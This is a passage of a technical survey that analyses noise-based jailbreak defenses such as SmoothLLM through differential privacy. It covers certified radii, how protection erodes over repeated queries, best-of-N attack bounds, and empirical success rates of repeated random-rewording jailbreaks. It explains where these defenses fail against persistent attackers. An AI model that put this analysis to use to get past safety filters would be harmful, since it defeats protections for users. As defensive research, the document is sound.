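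Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt on six open models. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that rely on their meaning to persuade the model, for example through role-play or hypothetical scenarios. The average success rate was 13.3% without the defense and 15.2% with it. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%.

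If the noise leaves a prompt's meaning intact, α should be close to the model's own refusal rate for that prompt, and the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. Pratap and colleagues instead explain such failures by saying that α falls to zero for these prompts, so the vote repeats what the undefended model would do. That can't be quite right, because at α = 0 every copy would get a harmful answer, and four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense.

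But amplification is too weak to explain the Phi-4 result. A ten-copy vote with this tie rule can multiply an average compliance rate by at most about 1.23, enough to raise 24% to about 30%. The rest of the increase would have to come from chance or, as Pratap and colleagues suggest, from the noise making Phi-4 less likely to refuse. The increase was statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but the team made many comparisons without correcting for them.

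Exam questions provide clearer evidence of the reversal. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Taking the most common answer lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both, because the gains on some questions were large. A defender who checked only the average success rate of a vote could miss the same pattern in jailbreaks.

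Voting tends to help where models already do well. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of safety questions, voting improved 18 of 20 models, all of which averaged above 49% accuracy.

### What more copies can't fix

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. If the judge instead mislabels 1% of harmful answers as harmless, then at α = 0.9 about one in 900 of the answers it labels harmless is actually harmful. SmoothLLM returns a random answer with the winning label, so it returns a harmful one about 0.11% of the time, seven or eight times as often as a ten-copy vote fails with a perfect judge. Extra copies don't lower this rate. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the attacker has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer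 in 1,000 attempts.

The vote formula also assumes that the copies are independent. That holds for any one prompt, but not for an average over many prompts that differ in robustness.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a similar problem with the old argument that large juries are almost always right. They see a tension between its two assumptions, that jurors vote independently and that each is likely to be right. They conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. In a smoothing defense, the votes are independent once the prompt is fixed, but nothing then guarantees that α is above one half for that prompt.

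Defenders estimate α from past attacks, and a new attack may be harder to disrupt. If α is 0.8 instead of 0.9, a ten-copy vote fails about 43 times as often. The vote on a single query gives little information about α. By a standard calculation that Pratap and colleagues use, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show with 95% confidence that α is above 0.5. Ten harmless answers out of ten show only that α is above 0.69 at the same confidence level, and at α = 0.7 the vote would fail about once in 21 queries. The defender could get a much better estimate by pooling the votes from many queries, but only if the attacker keeps sending the same prompt.

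## Why is smoothing the same mathematics as differential privacy?

Smoothing and differential privacy both add noise so that a small change in the input has little effect on the output. Differential privacy puts an exact limit on that effect, and this limit implies both the certified radius of a smoothed classifier and a bound on how much an attacker can gain by editing a prompt.

### Hiding one person's record

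Organizations used to protect people in published data mainly by removing their names. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes two cases where this failed. The New York Times de-anonymized search logs that AOL had released, and two researchers de-anonymized a Netflix dataset. Differential privacy instead adds noise to whatever an organization computes from the data. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it.

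Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average cholesterol level of 1,000 patients. Anyone who knew 999 of the levels could work out the last one from the exact average, so the hospital adds random noise first. If all levels lie between 100 and 300, changing one patient's level moves the average by at most 0.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is enough to obscure that change, and the average is still about as useful.

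Two databases are neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

ε limits the factor by which a probability can grow, and δ allows a small additional increase. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that has a 10% probability for one database has at most about an 11% probability for its neighbor.

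Dong and colleagues explain the definition of differential privacy through an attacker who tries to find out whether Alice is in a database. Suppose the attacker's test wrongly reports her absent 5% of the time when she is there. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the test can correctly report her absent at most 5.5% of the time when she isn't, which is barely better than guessing.

### From records to pixels

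The inequality doesn't require the records to belong to people. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are then neighbors if they are within distance r of each other, and M is a classifier that adds noise to the image before labeling it. *WordDP*, a defense described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), does the same for text, with a sentence as the database and its words as the records.

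Differential privacy is used here for its mathematics, not to protect anyone's privacy, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this use of privacy "conceptual rather than sociological". Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, showed that a general form of differential privacy and a general form of robustness have the same definition, provided that the robustness holds for practically every input.

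Lecuyer and colleagues called their defense PixelDP, and it was the first to derive a certificate from differential privacy. As before, let p₊ be the probability of the top label under the noise and p₋ that of the runner-up. (PixelDP itself averages the classifier's scores, but the argument is the same.) By the privacy inequality, an edit within distance r can

- lower the top label's probability to no less than (p₊ − δ) / e^ε, and
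- raise any other label's probability to no more than e^ε · p₋ + δ.

The top label stays on top if the lower limit is above the upper one, which is true when

p₊ > e^(2ε) · p₋ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

In the earlier example, the classifier labels the image "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10%. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.40, so the condition holds. After any edit within the distance, the probability of "cat" is still at least 52%, and that of "dog" is at most 21%. With ε = 1 and the same δ, the right side is 0.92 and the certificate fails, because "cat" might drop to 31% while "dog" rises to 32%.

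In PixelDP, a larger δ only means that the top label needs a wider lead, whereas in privacy people often think of δ as the chance that the protection fails completely. The certificate can be wrong only because the defense estimates the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies.

### Why the noise can protect a model of any size

Differential privacy survives post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private procedure's output, without using the input again, is just as private. A defender can therefore add noise near the start of a network, and the privacy guarantee holds whatever the later layers compute. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large image classifier from Google. On ImageNet, the combined network labeled 60% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

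This condition matters for RESTA and for the version of SmoothLLM that answers the unscrambled prompt, because both return to the original prompt partway through. A privacy bound could cover RESTA's first 20 tokens or SmoothLLM's vote, but not the text the model then generates from the original prompt.

### Why PixelDP's radius was too small

PixelDP's certificates are valid but much smaller than they need to be. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traces how later work enlarged them. A bound based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, came next. Then Cohen and colleagues treated the problem as a statistical test between two distributions of noisy images and found the largest radius certifiable from p₊ and p₋. They replaced the name PixelDP with "randomized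 smoothing" because their analysis no longer used differential privacy.

The formulas give these radii for the "cat" image with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5:

| Analysis | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 0.20 |
| Rényi divergence, 2018 | 0.52 |
| Hypothesis testing, 2019 | 0.64 |

The noise and the classifier are the same in all three rows, so the image was always safe up to 0.64.

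Much of PixelDP's loss arises because a standard formula for the privacy of Gaussian noise overstates δ. At PixelDP's radius of 0.20, the best choice of ε is about 0.94. The formula then gives δ = 0.07, but the exact value is about 0.002.

PixelDP also certifies a smaller radius than it could because it bounds each label's probability separately. In the failed example above, "dog" could rise to at most 32%. With only two labels, "cat" must then keep at least 68%, so the label could not change. The condition still failed because it doesn't use the fact that the probabilities add up to one.

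### How privacy gives the exact radius

Dong and colleagues developed a more precise form of differential privacy, called f-differential privacy. It again considers an attacker who tries to tell two neighboring inputs apart. The attacker's test can raise a false alarm, by reporting the second input when the first was used, or miss, by reporting the first when the second was used. Any test with false alarm rate a has a miss rate of at least f(a). A single pair (ε, δ) captures only part of the curve f.

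For Gaussian noise, the curve has a simple formula. Suppose the attacker sees one number, drawn from one of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centers are μ apart. The best test picks the higher curve whenever the number exceeds some threshold. A false alarm rate of a requires a threshold of Φ⁻¹(1 − a), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, as before. The test misses when a number from the higher curve falls below that threshold, which happens with probability

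G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

A procedure has μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling its neighboring inputs apart is at least this hard. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7%, which leaves practically no privacy. The hospital's average has μ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Lyu and colleagues used this to derive the radius that Cohen and colleagues had found without privacy. Their proof has four steps:

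1. Moving an image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, so telling the two clouds apart is like telling apart two bell curves with μ = r/σ.
2. The classifier sees only the noisy image. By post-processing, its label can't make the two images any easier to tell apart.
3. The label can itself serve as a test. Consider a test that reports "edited" whenever the label is the runner-up. Its false alarm rate is at most p₋, so its miss rate is at least G_μ(p₋). The runner-up's probability after the edit is therefore at most 1 − G_μ(p₋), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₋) + μ). A test that reports "edited" whenever the label is anything but the top one shows in the same way that the top label keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − μ).
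4. The top label stays on top as long as Φ⁻¹(p₊) − μ is at least Φ⁻¹(p₋) + μ. The largest μ that satisfies this is half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p₊) and Φ⁻¹(p₋), and multiplying it by σ gives the certified radius.

For the "cat" image, the largest μ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Dong and colleagues also show that the curve G_μ is equivalent to an infinite list of (ε, δ) pairs. For the "cat" image, one of these pairs is enough to give the full radius. At a distance of 0.64, ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27 limit "dog" to exactly 50%. A δ of 0.27 is too large for a hospital's privacy guarantee, but it is small enough for a classifier with 90% confidence in its label.

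The connection lets researchers reuse results from privacy research. Lyu and colleagues used the rules for combining several private steps to certify a defense that first finds the important parts of an image and then classifies it. Zheng and colleagues adapted a privacy argument to show how much noise any defense of this type needs, and found that Gaussian noise is close to the minimum when changes to the input are measured by straight-line distance. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses f-differential privacy to produce certificates that can cover training as well as the classification of new inputs.

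### What the bound means for a jailbreak

A privacy attacker studies the output to learn about a secret input, while a jailbreak attacker writes the input to get a particular kind of output. The same inequality applies to both because it limits the probability of every output, whether or not the attacker knows the input.

To apply the differential privacy guarantee to a jailbreak, let S be the set of harmful answers. If a request gets a harmful answer with probability p₀, an edited version within distance r gets one with probability at most e^ε · p₀ + δ. For Gaussian noise, the exact limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ), where μ = r/σ. The table shows this limit for one noisy pass through a model that never sees the original prompt.

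| Harmful answers before the edit (p₀) | Limit at μ = 0.5 | Limit at μ = 1 | Limit at μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 75% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 96% |

These are worst cases, and a real edit may achieve much less. But even at μ = 0.5, which is reasonable for privacy, an edit could make a rare harmful answer about five times as likely. This hardly affects a majority vote as long as that answer's probability stays well below one half, but it matters much more when an attacker can try a single noisy pass thousands of times.

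The bound limits only how much the edit can help the attacker. If the model already answers the unedited request 40% of the time, the bound does not reduce that 40%. Zheng and colleagues note in a footnote that certified robustness guarantees only that the altered input gets the same prediction as the original, and that prediction may be wrong.

Differential privacy has the same limitation. Dwork (2011) illustrates it with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. They would have risen even without her data in the study. Differential privacy limits the harm from her participation, not from the finding. In a jailbreak, the edit corresponds to Mary's participation and the request to the finding.

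The bound is therefore most useful against attack suffixes that fall within the radius, because the model usually refuses the same request without the suffix. A persuasive role-play prompt has no obvious unedited version, and the nearest prompt that the model reliably refuses may be far outside the radius. A certificate can even help the attacker, because a smoothed filter that wrongly labels a jailbreak prompt harmless by a wide margin provably gives every prompt within the radius the same label.

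The noise gives every input the same privacy, but the top label's lead varies by input, and an attacker can look for inputs where that lead is small.

### How far apart are two prompts?

Privacy researchers have a natural unit of change, one person's record, but text has no such unit. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Zhao notes that even for images, the usual distance measures are imperfect proxies for human perception.

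Cheng and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the number of tokens it replaces. They divide each prompt into structural tokens and tokens that carry its meaning, and assume that the attacker can change only the tokens that carry meaning. Their guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who changes even one structural token.

Their proof is a special case of PixelDP's. For two prompts that differ in only one token, noise that hides that token with probability ρ satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − ρ. PixelDP's condition then becomes p₊ > p₋ + 2(1 − ρ), which is the same gap that their proof requires.

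Distance between embeddings is difficult to use as a measure because some regions of the embedding space are crowded with words and others are sparse. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) examines a method that replaces a word by adding noise to its embedding. When the noise is strong, words in crowded regions are more likely to turn into dissimilar words, so the paper proposes noise that adapts to how crowded each region is. A certified radius in embedding space has a similar problem, since the same radius can cover many words in one region and hardly any in another.

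### Using robustness to protect privacy

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the connection in reverse, using certified robustness to keep a person's input to a model private. For example, a health service might recommend insulin partly because of a user's body mass index. Someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age, sex and height could narrow down that index. If the recommendation provably stays the same across a range of index values, the observer can't tell from it which of those values is the user's.

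Jin and colleagues prove that an observer has almost no advantage in telling the true input from any other within the certified radius. Their proof requires the published answer to stay the same throughout that radius, but the result of a vote over a few copies may change. In the earlier example, a vote over 11 copies near the edge of the radius returned "dog" about 41% of the time, and an observer who saw that label would have good reason to think the image was not the original.

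In one experiment, Jin and colleagues defended a face classifier against attackers who reconstruct typical training images by repeatedly adjusting an input and watching the label. Smoothing cut the attackers' success rate from 73% to 4%. With less protection, the smoothed classifier kept its accuracy at 98.4%, and the attackers succeeded 21% of the time. Adding noise during training, the more common way to use differential privacy in machine learning, lowered accuracy to 61.7% for about the same protection.

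Smoothing did not stop attackers from copying the model through distillation, in which the attacker sends many different inputs and trains a new model on the answers. Each answer reveals little about the exact input behind it, but together the answers reveal how the model behaves.

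## What happens to the guarantee over N queries?

Repeated queries weaken a noise-based guarantee at a rate that depends on how the attacker uses the answers. If the attacker needs only one success, the risk over N queries is at most N times the risk of a single query. An attacker who pools the answers can average out the noise, so N answers can reveal as much as one answer with √N times less noise. The composition rules of differential privacy have to allow for pooling, so they greatly overestimate the risk from an attacker who needs only one success.

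### Three composition rules

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who pays for health insurance and regularly receives a count of the employees in cancer treatment. A single count doesn't identify anyone, but if the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment. Adding fresh noise to every count hides the difference, although each further count still gives the employer a little more evidence.

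Composition rules limit how much evidence can build up over N answers:

| Rule | Guarantee for each query | Guarantee for all N queries together |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (ε, δ) | (Nε, Nδ) |
| Advanced | (ε, δ) | (ε√(2N ln(1/δ′)) + Nε(e^ε − 1), Nδ + δ′) |
| Gaussian | μ | μ√N |

All three rules require fresh, independent noise for every query. Each query must also meet its own guarantee regardless of the earlier answers. In the advanced rule, δ′ is a small probability that the analyst chooses, and a smaller δ′ makes the total ε larger.

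When δ = 0, any one answer is at most e^ε times as likely for an input as for its neighbor. These factors multiply across independent answers, so a sequence of N answers is at most e^(Nε) times as likely for the input as for its neighbor.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published the advanced rule in 2010. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the exact limit and a procedure that reaches it. The table compares the total ε under these rules when each query has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and δ′ is one in a million.

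| Queries (N) | Basic | Advanced | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 97 |

The basic rule gives the smaller total up to about 35 queries, and the advanced rule does after that. At 100 queries, the advanced rule allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 550 and the basic rule by a factor of 22,000. At 10,000 queries, even the exact limit is far too large to give any protection.

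### Why the total grows more slowly than Nε

Steinke explains the improvement with the privacy loss, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under one input than under its neighbor. A positive loss is evidence for the first input and a negative loss for the second. The losses of independent answers add up.

With ε = 0.1, no single answer can add more than 0.1 to the total. In the worst case, an answer drawn from the first input adds 0.1 with probability 52.5% and otherwise subtracts 0.1. After 100 answers, the total is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches the basic rule's limit of 10 only if every answer adds 0.1, which happens about once in 10²⁸ series. If the analyst can't ignore rare events, the guarantee has to cover that series, and Steinke shows that the basic rule is then the best possible. The δ′ in the advanced rule lets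 the analyst ignore such events.

One term of the advanced formula corresponds to the spread of this total and grows with √N, while the other corresponds to its average and grows with N. At ε = 0.1, the spread term is larger up to about 2,500 queries. After that, the total grows roughly in proportion to N, as it does under the basic rule, but at about a tenth of the rate.

No single pair of ε and δ describes the result of composition exactly, which is one reason Dong and colleagues proposed Gaussian differential privacy. They prove that after many small leaks of almost any kind, the combined guarantee is approximately Gaussian. In the example with ε = 0.1, the parameter of that guarantee, μ, is about 1 after 100 queries and 10 after 10,000. Dong and colleagues write that if every query leaks the same fixed amount, the combination becomes "blatantly non-private" as N grows.

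An analyst who knows more about each step can sometimes prove a stronger overall guarantee. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how Ghazi and coworkers tightened the exact limit for procedures that also satisfy a second guarantee with ε = 0, which caps the absolute change in any probability.

### An attacker who edits the prompt every time

The advanced rule holds even for an attacker who changes the question after every answer. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan defined composition through an experiment with a hidden switch that stays fixed throughout. In each round, the attacker names two neighboring databases, and the switch determines which one the system uses. After seeing the answer, the attacker can choose a different pair, question and private procedure for the next round. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine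 Learning* (2024) states the advanced rule for this setting.

The setting suits jailbreaks because an attacker who keeps editing a prompt also produces a new pair in each round, made up of the latest edited prompt and a nearby prompt that the model almost always refuses. The inequality holds even though the attacker knows which of the two the model received. It limits how much more likely any series of N answers is with the edited prompts than with their refused neighbors.

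The two prompts in each pair must be close together. If the attacker keeps editing the same prompt, it moves further from the refused one, and the guarantee for each query gets weaker. Dong and colleagues show that k steps of distance multiply μ by k, whereas k queries multiply it only by √k. Doubling the distance from the refused prompt therefore increases the total as much as quadrupling the number of queries.

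When edits differ in size, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so the largest edits dominate. Ninety-nine queries with μ = 0.1 and one with μ = 2 give a total of 2.2, and the one large edit would give 2 by itself. This formula assumes that the sizes are fixed in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that lets each size depend on earlier results, provided that the sum of squares stays below a preset cap. Its classifier rebuilds an image from pure noise in many small steps, each guided by the original, and stops using the original once the sum reaches the cap.

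### When the certified radius shrinks

Lyu and colleagues used Gaussian composition to certify a classifier that looks at an image several times, with fresh noise each time, before it chooses a label. If look i has noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the certified radius is

r = (Φ⁻¹(p₊) − Φ⁻¹(p₋)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_N²)).

If the noise level is the same for every query, the radius for N queries is the ordinary radius divided by √N. In the earlier "cat" example, the radius falls from 0.64 for one query to 0.32 for four and 0.064 for a hundred.

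The radius shrinks because averaging N equally noisy images produces one image with √N times less noise. Lyu and colleagues point out that the radius is the same as for a single look at that cleaner image. Part of the lost radius may come back, because a classifier is usually more confident on a cleaner image, which raises p₊. To keep the original radius, a defender has to add more noise to each look, for example σ = 0.71 in each of two looks instead of σ = 0.5 in one.

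The radius shrinks when a single decision uses N noisy copies of the same text. For example, a filter might add new noise to the text at every turn of a conversation and base its decision on all the copies so far. The radius doesn't shrink over N separate decisions, because the ideal smoothed decision on a prompt and its radius stay the same however many times the prompt is submitted.

Lecuyer and colleagues make a similar point about the noisy copies within one query. Their classifier runs many copies to estimate an average score, and the estimate gets less private with each copy. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which depends only on the true average being stable, so no composition rule is needed. They acknowledge that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same input many times.

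### One success in N attempts

An attacker who needs only one harmful answer doesn't have to combine evidence, so a much simpler bound applies. This bound is an elementary derivation, not a published composition theorem.

Suppose that every prompt the attacker sends is close to some prompt that gets a harmful answer with probability at most p₀. "Close" means within the distance for which the noise guarantees ε and δ. By the privacy inequality, each attempt then succeeds with probability at most e^ε · p₀ + δ. Because the noise is fresh, this limit holds whatever the attacker has learned from earlier answers. The chance of at least one success can't be larger than the sum of the chances for the individual attempts, so the total risk is at most

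N(e^ε · p₀ + δ).

The bound on the risk grows in proportion to the number of queries, N, which does not change the exponent in the bound for a single query. If q is the bound for one query, a slightly tighter bound for N queries is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is the same formula as the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts that each succeed with probability q.

Noise with μ = 0.5 implies many (ε, δ) pairs. For a request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries without any edit, the pair ε = 1.73 and δ = 0.000076 gives the tightest bound. An edit can raise the success rate to at most e^1.73 × 0.01% + 0.0076%, or about 0.064%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is at most about 6%.

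Under Gaussian composition, the total μ after 100 queries is 0.5 × √100 = 5. Without edits, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is about 1%. Under the Gaussian limit, edits could raise that chance to as much as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + 5), which is more than 99%.

| Attempts (N) | No edits | Direct bound, with edits | Gaussian composition, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
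| 100 | 1.0% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 47% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

Both calculations are correct, but composition has to cover every event defined on the 100 answers together, such as the average of 100 noisy readings exceeding some threshold. If that event has a 1% chance without edits, edits can raise it to 99.6%, because the average contains so little noise. The direct bound can ignore such events because it also uses the fact that each attempt succeeds or fails by itself.

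The direct bound is also the tightest possible given only μ and p₀. In the worst case, some edited prompt reaches the limit of 0.064%, and an attacker who finds it and keeps resending it succeeds with the probabilities in the table.

The bound worsens faster with larger edits than with more attempts. Doubling the attempts from 100 to 200 raises the bound from 6% to 12%, while doubling the distance raises it to 28%.

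### When the attacker pools the answers

Composition is the right calculation when each answer contains a little information about something hidden. In the earlier example, the noise in the hospital's cholesterol average had a standard deviation of 0.4, which gave μ = 0.5. If the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone can average the answers and reduce that standard deviation to 0.04, much too little to hide the patient.

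In the worst case, the attacker knows everyone else's level and has narrowed the patient's down to two values, 100 or 300. The table shows how often the attacker's best guess is wrong.

| Answers (N) | Total μ | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 31% |
| 36 | 3 | 7% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

Someone trying to jailbreak a model already knows the prompt, so the hidden information is about the defense. In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to know which of two wordings got through more often, when one succeeded 10% of the time and the other 15%. If one wording is an edit of the other, the Gaussian limit allows this gap only if μ is at least 0.245. At that value, the composition rule implies that any attacker needs at least about 180 answers to tell the wordings apart with error rates of 5%.

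That minimum applies to an attacker who sees the noisy input. Attackers who see only whether the model refused need about 470 answers, even if they know the two possible success rates in advance. Doubling the noise halves μ and quadruples the minimum, so noise can slow this kind of learning but can't stop it, because μ√N grows without limit as N increases.

Researchers use averaging when they test their own defenses. An attack on an image classifier often follows the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score. Random noise makes each gradient unreliable, so Lecuyer and colleagues, who had access to the model's internals, averaged the gradients from 20 draws of noise at every step of their attack. This cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5. They explain that without averaging, an attack might fail only because the gradients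 are noisy, even though images that fool the classifier exist.

### Why δ has to be far below 1/N

Both the direct bound and the composition rules contain the term Nδ. When δ equals 1/N, this term is already 1, so the bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Suppose a defense adds enough noise to give a small ε, but a software fault makes it skip the noise at random, on average once in 1,000 queries. This defense can still satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0.001, yet an attacker who makes 1,000 queries has a 63% chance that at least one reaches the model without any noise. Kairouz and colleagues give the exact total for δ after N queries as 1 − (1 − δ)^N (1 − δ′), which is smaller than Nδ + δ′ but still approaches 1 once N is much larger than 1/δ.

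To keep the Nδ term at or below 1% over 10,000 queries, a defender needs a δ of at most one in a million. Steinke gives the same figure as an example of a suitably small δ. For a million queries, δ would have to be at most one in 100 million.

The same amount of Gaussian noise can meet a smaller δ if ε is larger. At μ = 0.5, reducing δ from 0.000076 to 0.000001 raises ε from 1.73 to about 2.26.

Defenses that hide tokens don't have this option. If noise hides each token with 90% probability, changing one token gives ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. The changed token stays visible in one copy out of ten, and in the worst case the model gives a harmful answer every time it is visible. A majority vote can tolerate this, but if the defense acts on a single noisy copy, the attacker could have a 65% chance of success within ten queries. A δ small enough to certify the ideal smoothed decision may therefore be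 useless against repeated queries when the defense uses only one noisy copy.

### Keeping the best of N answers

If an attacker draws N answers from a model and keeps one, the kept answer is also at most N times as likely to be harmful as a single answer, because it can be harmful only if at least one of the N was. The same bound holds for any other property of the answer and for any way of choosing.

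In differential privacy, such factors are written as e^ε, so a factor of N corresponds to an ε of ln N, or 9.2 for 10,000 attempts. Edits with ε = 0.1 per query bring the total to 9.3, far below the 158 from advanced composition. The two totals measure slightly different things. The 9.3 compares the attacker's best answer with one answer to an unedited prompt, and it limits only how much a probability can rise. Choosing the best answer can reduce the probability of the worst answers to almost zero, and no ε of this size limits that drop.

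Developers use the same procedure to improve answers, by drawing several and showing the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each answer under this procedure. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given answer, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the best of N draws is that answer with probability

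F^N − (F⁻)^N.

The answer's probability in a single draw is F − F⁻. Since F and F⁻ both lie between 0 and 1, their Nth powers differ by at most N times that probability, which gives the factor of N again.

Beirami and colleagues mainly study the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed, weighted by how often the best-of-N procedure returns each answer. They prove that ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper limit on the divergence, not its exact value as many earlier papers had stated.

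The counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Choosing the best of N can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 8.2 for N = 10,000 and keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when every individual answer is so unlikely that the same one almost never comes up twice in N draws.

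For a jailbreak, the largest factor by which repetition raises an answer's probability matters more than the average factor, and rare answers have the largest factors. If an unwanted answer has a probability of one in 10,000, taking the best of 100 draws makes it 99.5 times as likely, nearly the full factor of N. If its probability is 1%, the factor is 63, and if it is 50%, the factor is 2.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also uses the largest ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same answer, to bound the error in imitating one model by drawing many answers from another. The factor of N is the minimum number of draws this imitation needs. If a jailbroken model gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, nobody can match that rate by choosing among fewer than 1,000 answers from the original.

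### Publishing only the best result

Privacy researchers face a related problem. They usually train a model on sensitive data many times with different settings and publish only the best version, but even the choice of settings can reveal something about the data. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) gives an example with 40 data points in which adding eight outliers visibly changed the best setting.

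If each run is ε-differentially private and the number of runs is fixed at N, the total privacy loss can reach Nε even if only the best result is published. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) shows this and avoids it by making the number of runs random. After each run, the researcher stops with some fixed probability and publishes the best result so far. The total privacy loss is then at most 3ε, regardless of the average number of runs.

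An example shows why making a random number of runs helps. Suppose each run passes or fails a test, and fails 50% of the time on one database and 54.8% of the time on its neighbor, a difference that differential privacy allows at ε = 0.1. If the researcher always makes 100 runs and publishes the best one, the published result is a failure only if all 100 runs failed, which is nearly 9,000 times as likely on the second database as on the first. If the researcher instead stops after each run with a probability of 1%, the average is still 100 runs, but a published failure usually means that there were only a few. A published failure is then only 1.2 times as likely on the second database.

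The privacy loss depends on how the researcher chooses the number of runs. Papernot and Steinke lower it to 2ε by drawing the number from the logarithmic distribution instead. Liu and Talwar also reach 2ε when the researcher knows the target score in advance and stops at the first run that achieves it. They show that a factor of two is unavoidable even in simple settings.

Privacy also makes the search take longer. Without a privacy requirement, seven runs give a 99% chance that at least one is as good as the median run. With the random number of runs and a privacy loss of 3ε, the same chance requires on the order of 100 runs. *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* (2024) shows that allowing a privacy loss of 6ε can reduce this to roughly 20, ignoring constant factors, and that no method can do much better.

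These results don't protect a model against a persistent attacker, because the attacker sees every answer. The privacy guarantee depends on the researcher discarding all but one output and hiding how many there were. A jailbreak attacker can average the failures and also learn from how many there were. A prompt that works 10% of the time takes ten attempts on average to succeed once, while one that works 15% of the time takes fewer than seven. The attacker also decides when to stop, so the defender can't make the number of attempts random.

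A defender could use private selection within a single query. A chatbot that drafts several answers and shows only the highest-scoring one could randomize the number of drafts. If each draft had ε = 0.1, the answer shown would have an ε of 0.2 or 0.3, regardless of the average number of drafts. This ε would still add up over the attacker's N queries.

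## How fast does protection fall on real models?

An attacker who keeps trying succeeds far more often than a single-attempt score suggests. In the best-known experiment, randomly changing the wording of requests got a leading model to give harmful answers to 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The success rate rises more slowly than it would if every request were equally hard, and researchers disagree about how it changes when the number of attempts is large.

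### Ten thousand attempts per request

Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, up to 10,000 times. Each attempt randomly altered the text but left it readable. They stopped trying a request when GPT-4o, used as a judge, labeled an answer harmful. They then read every flagged answer and counted it as a success if it gave any relevant help, even if incomplete.

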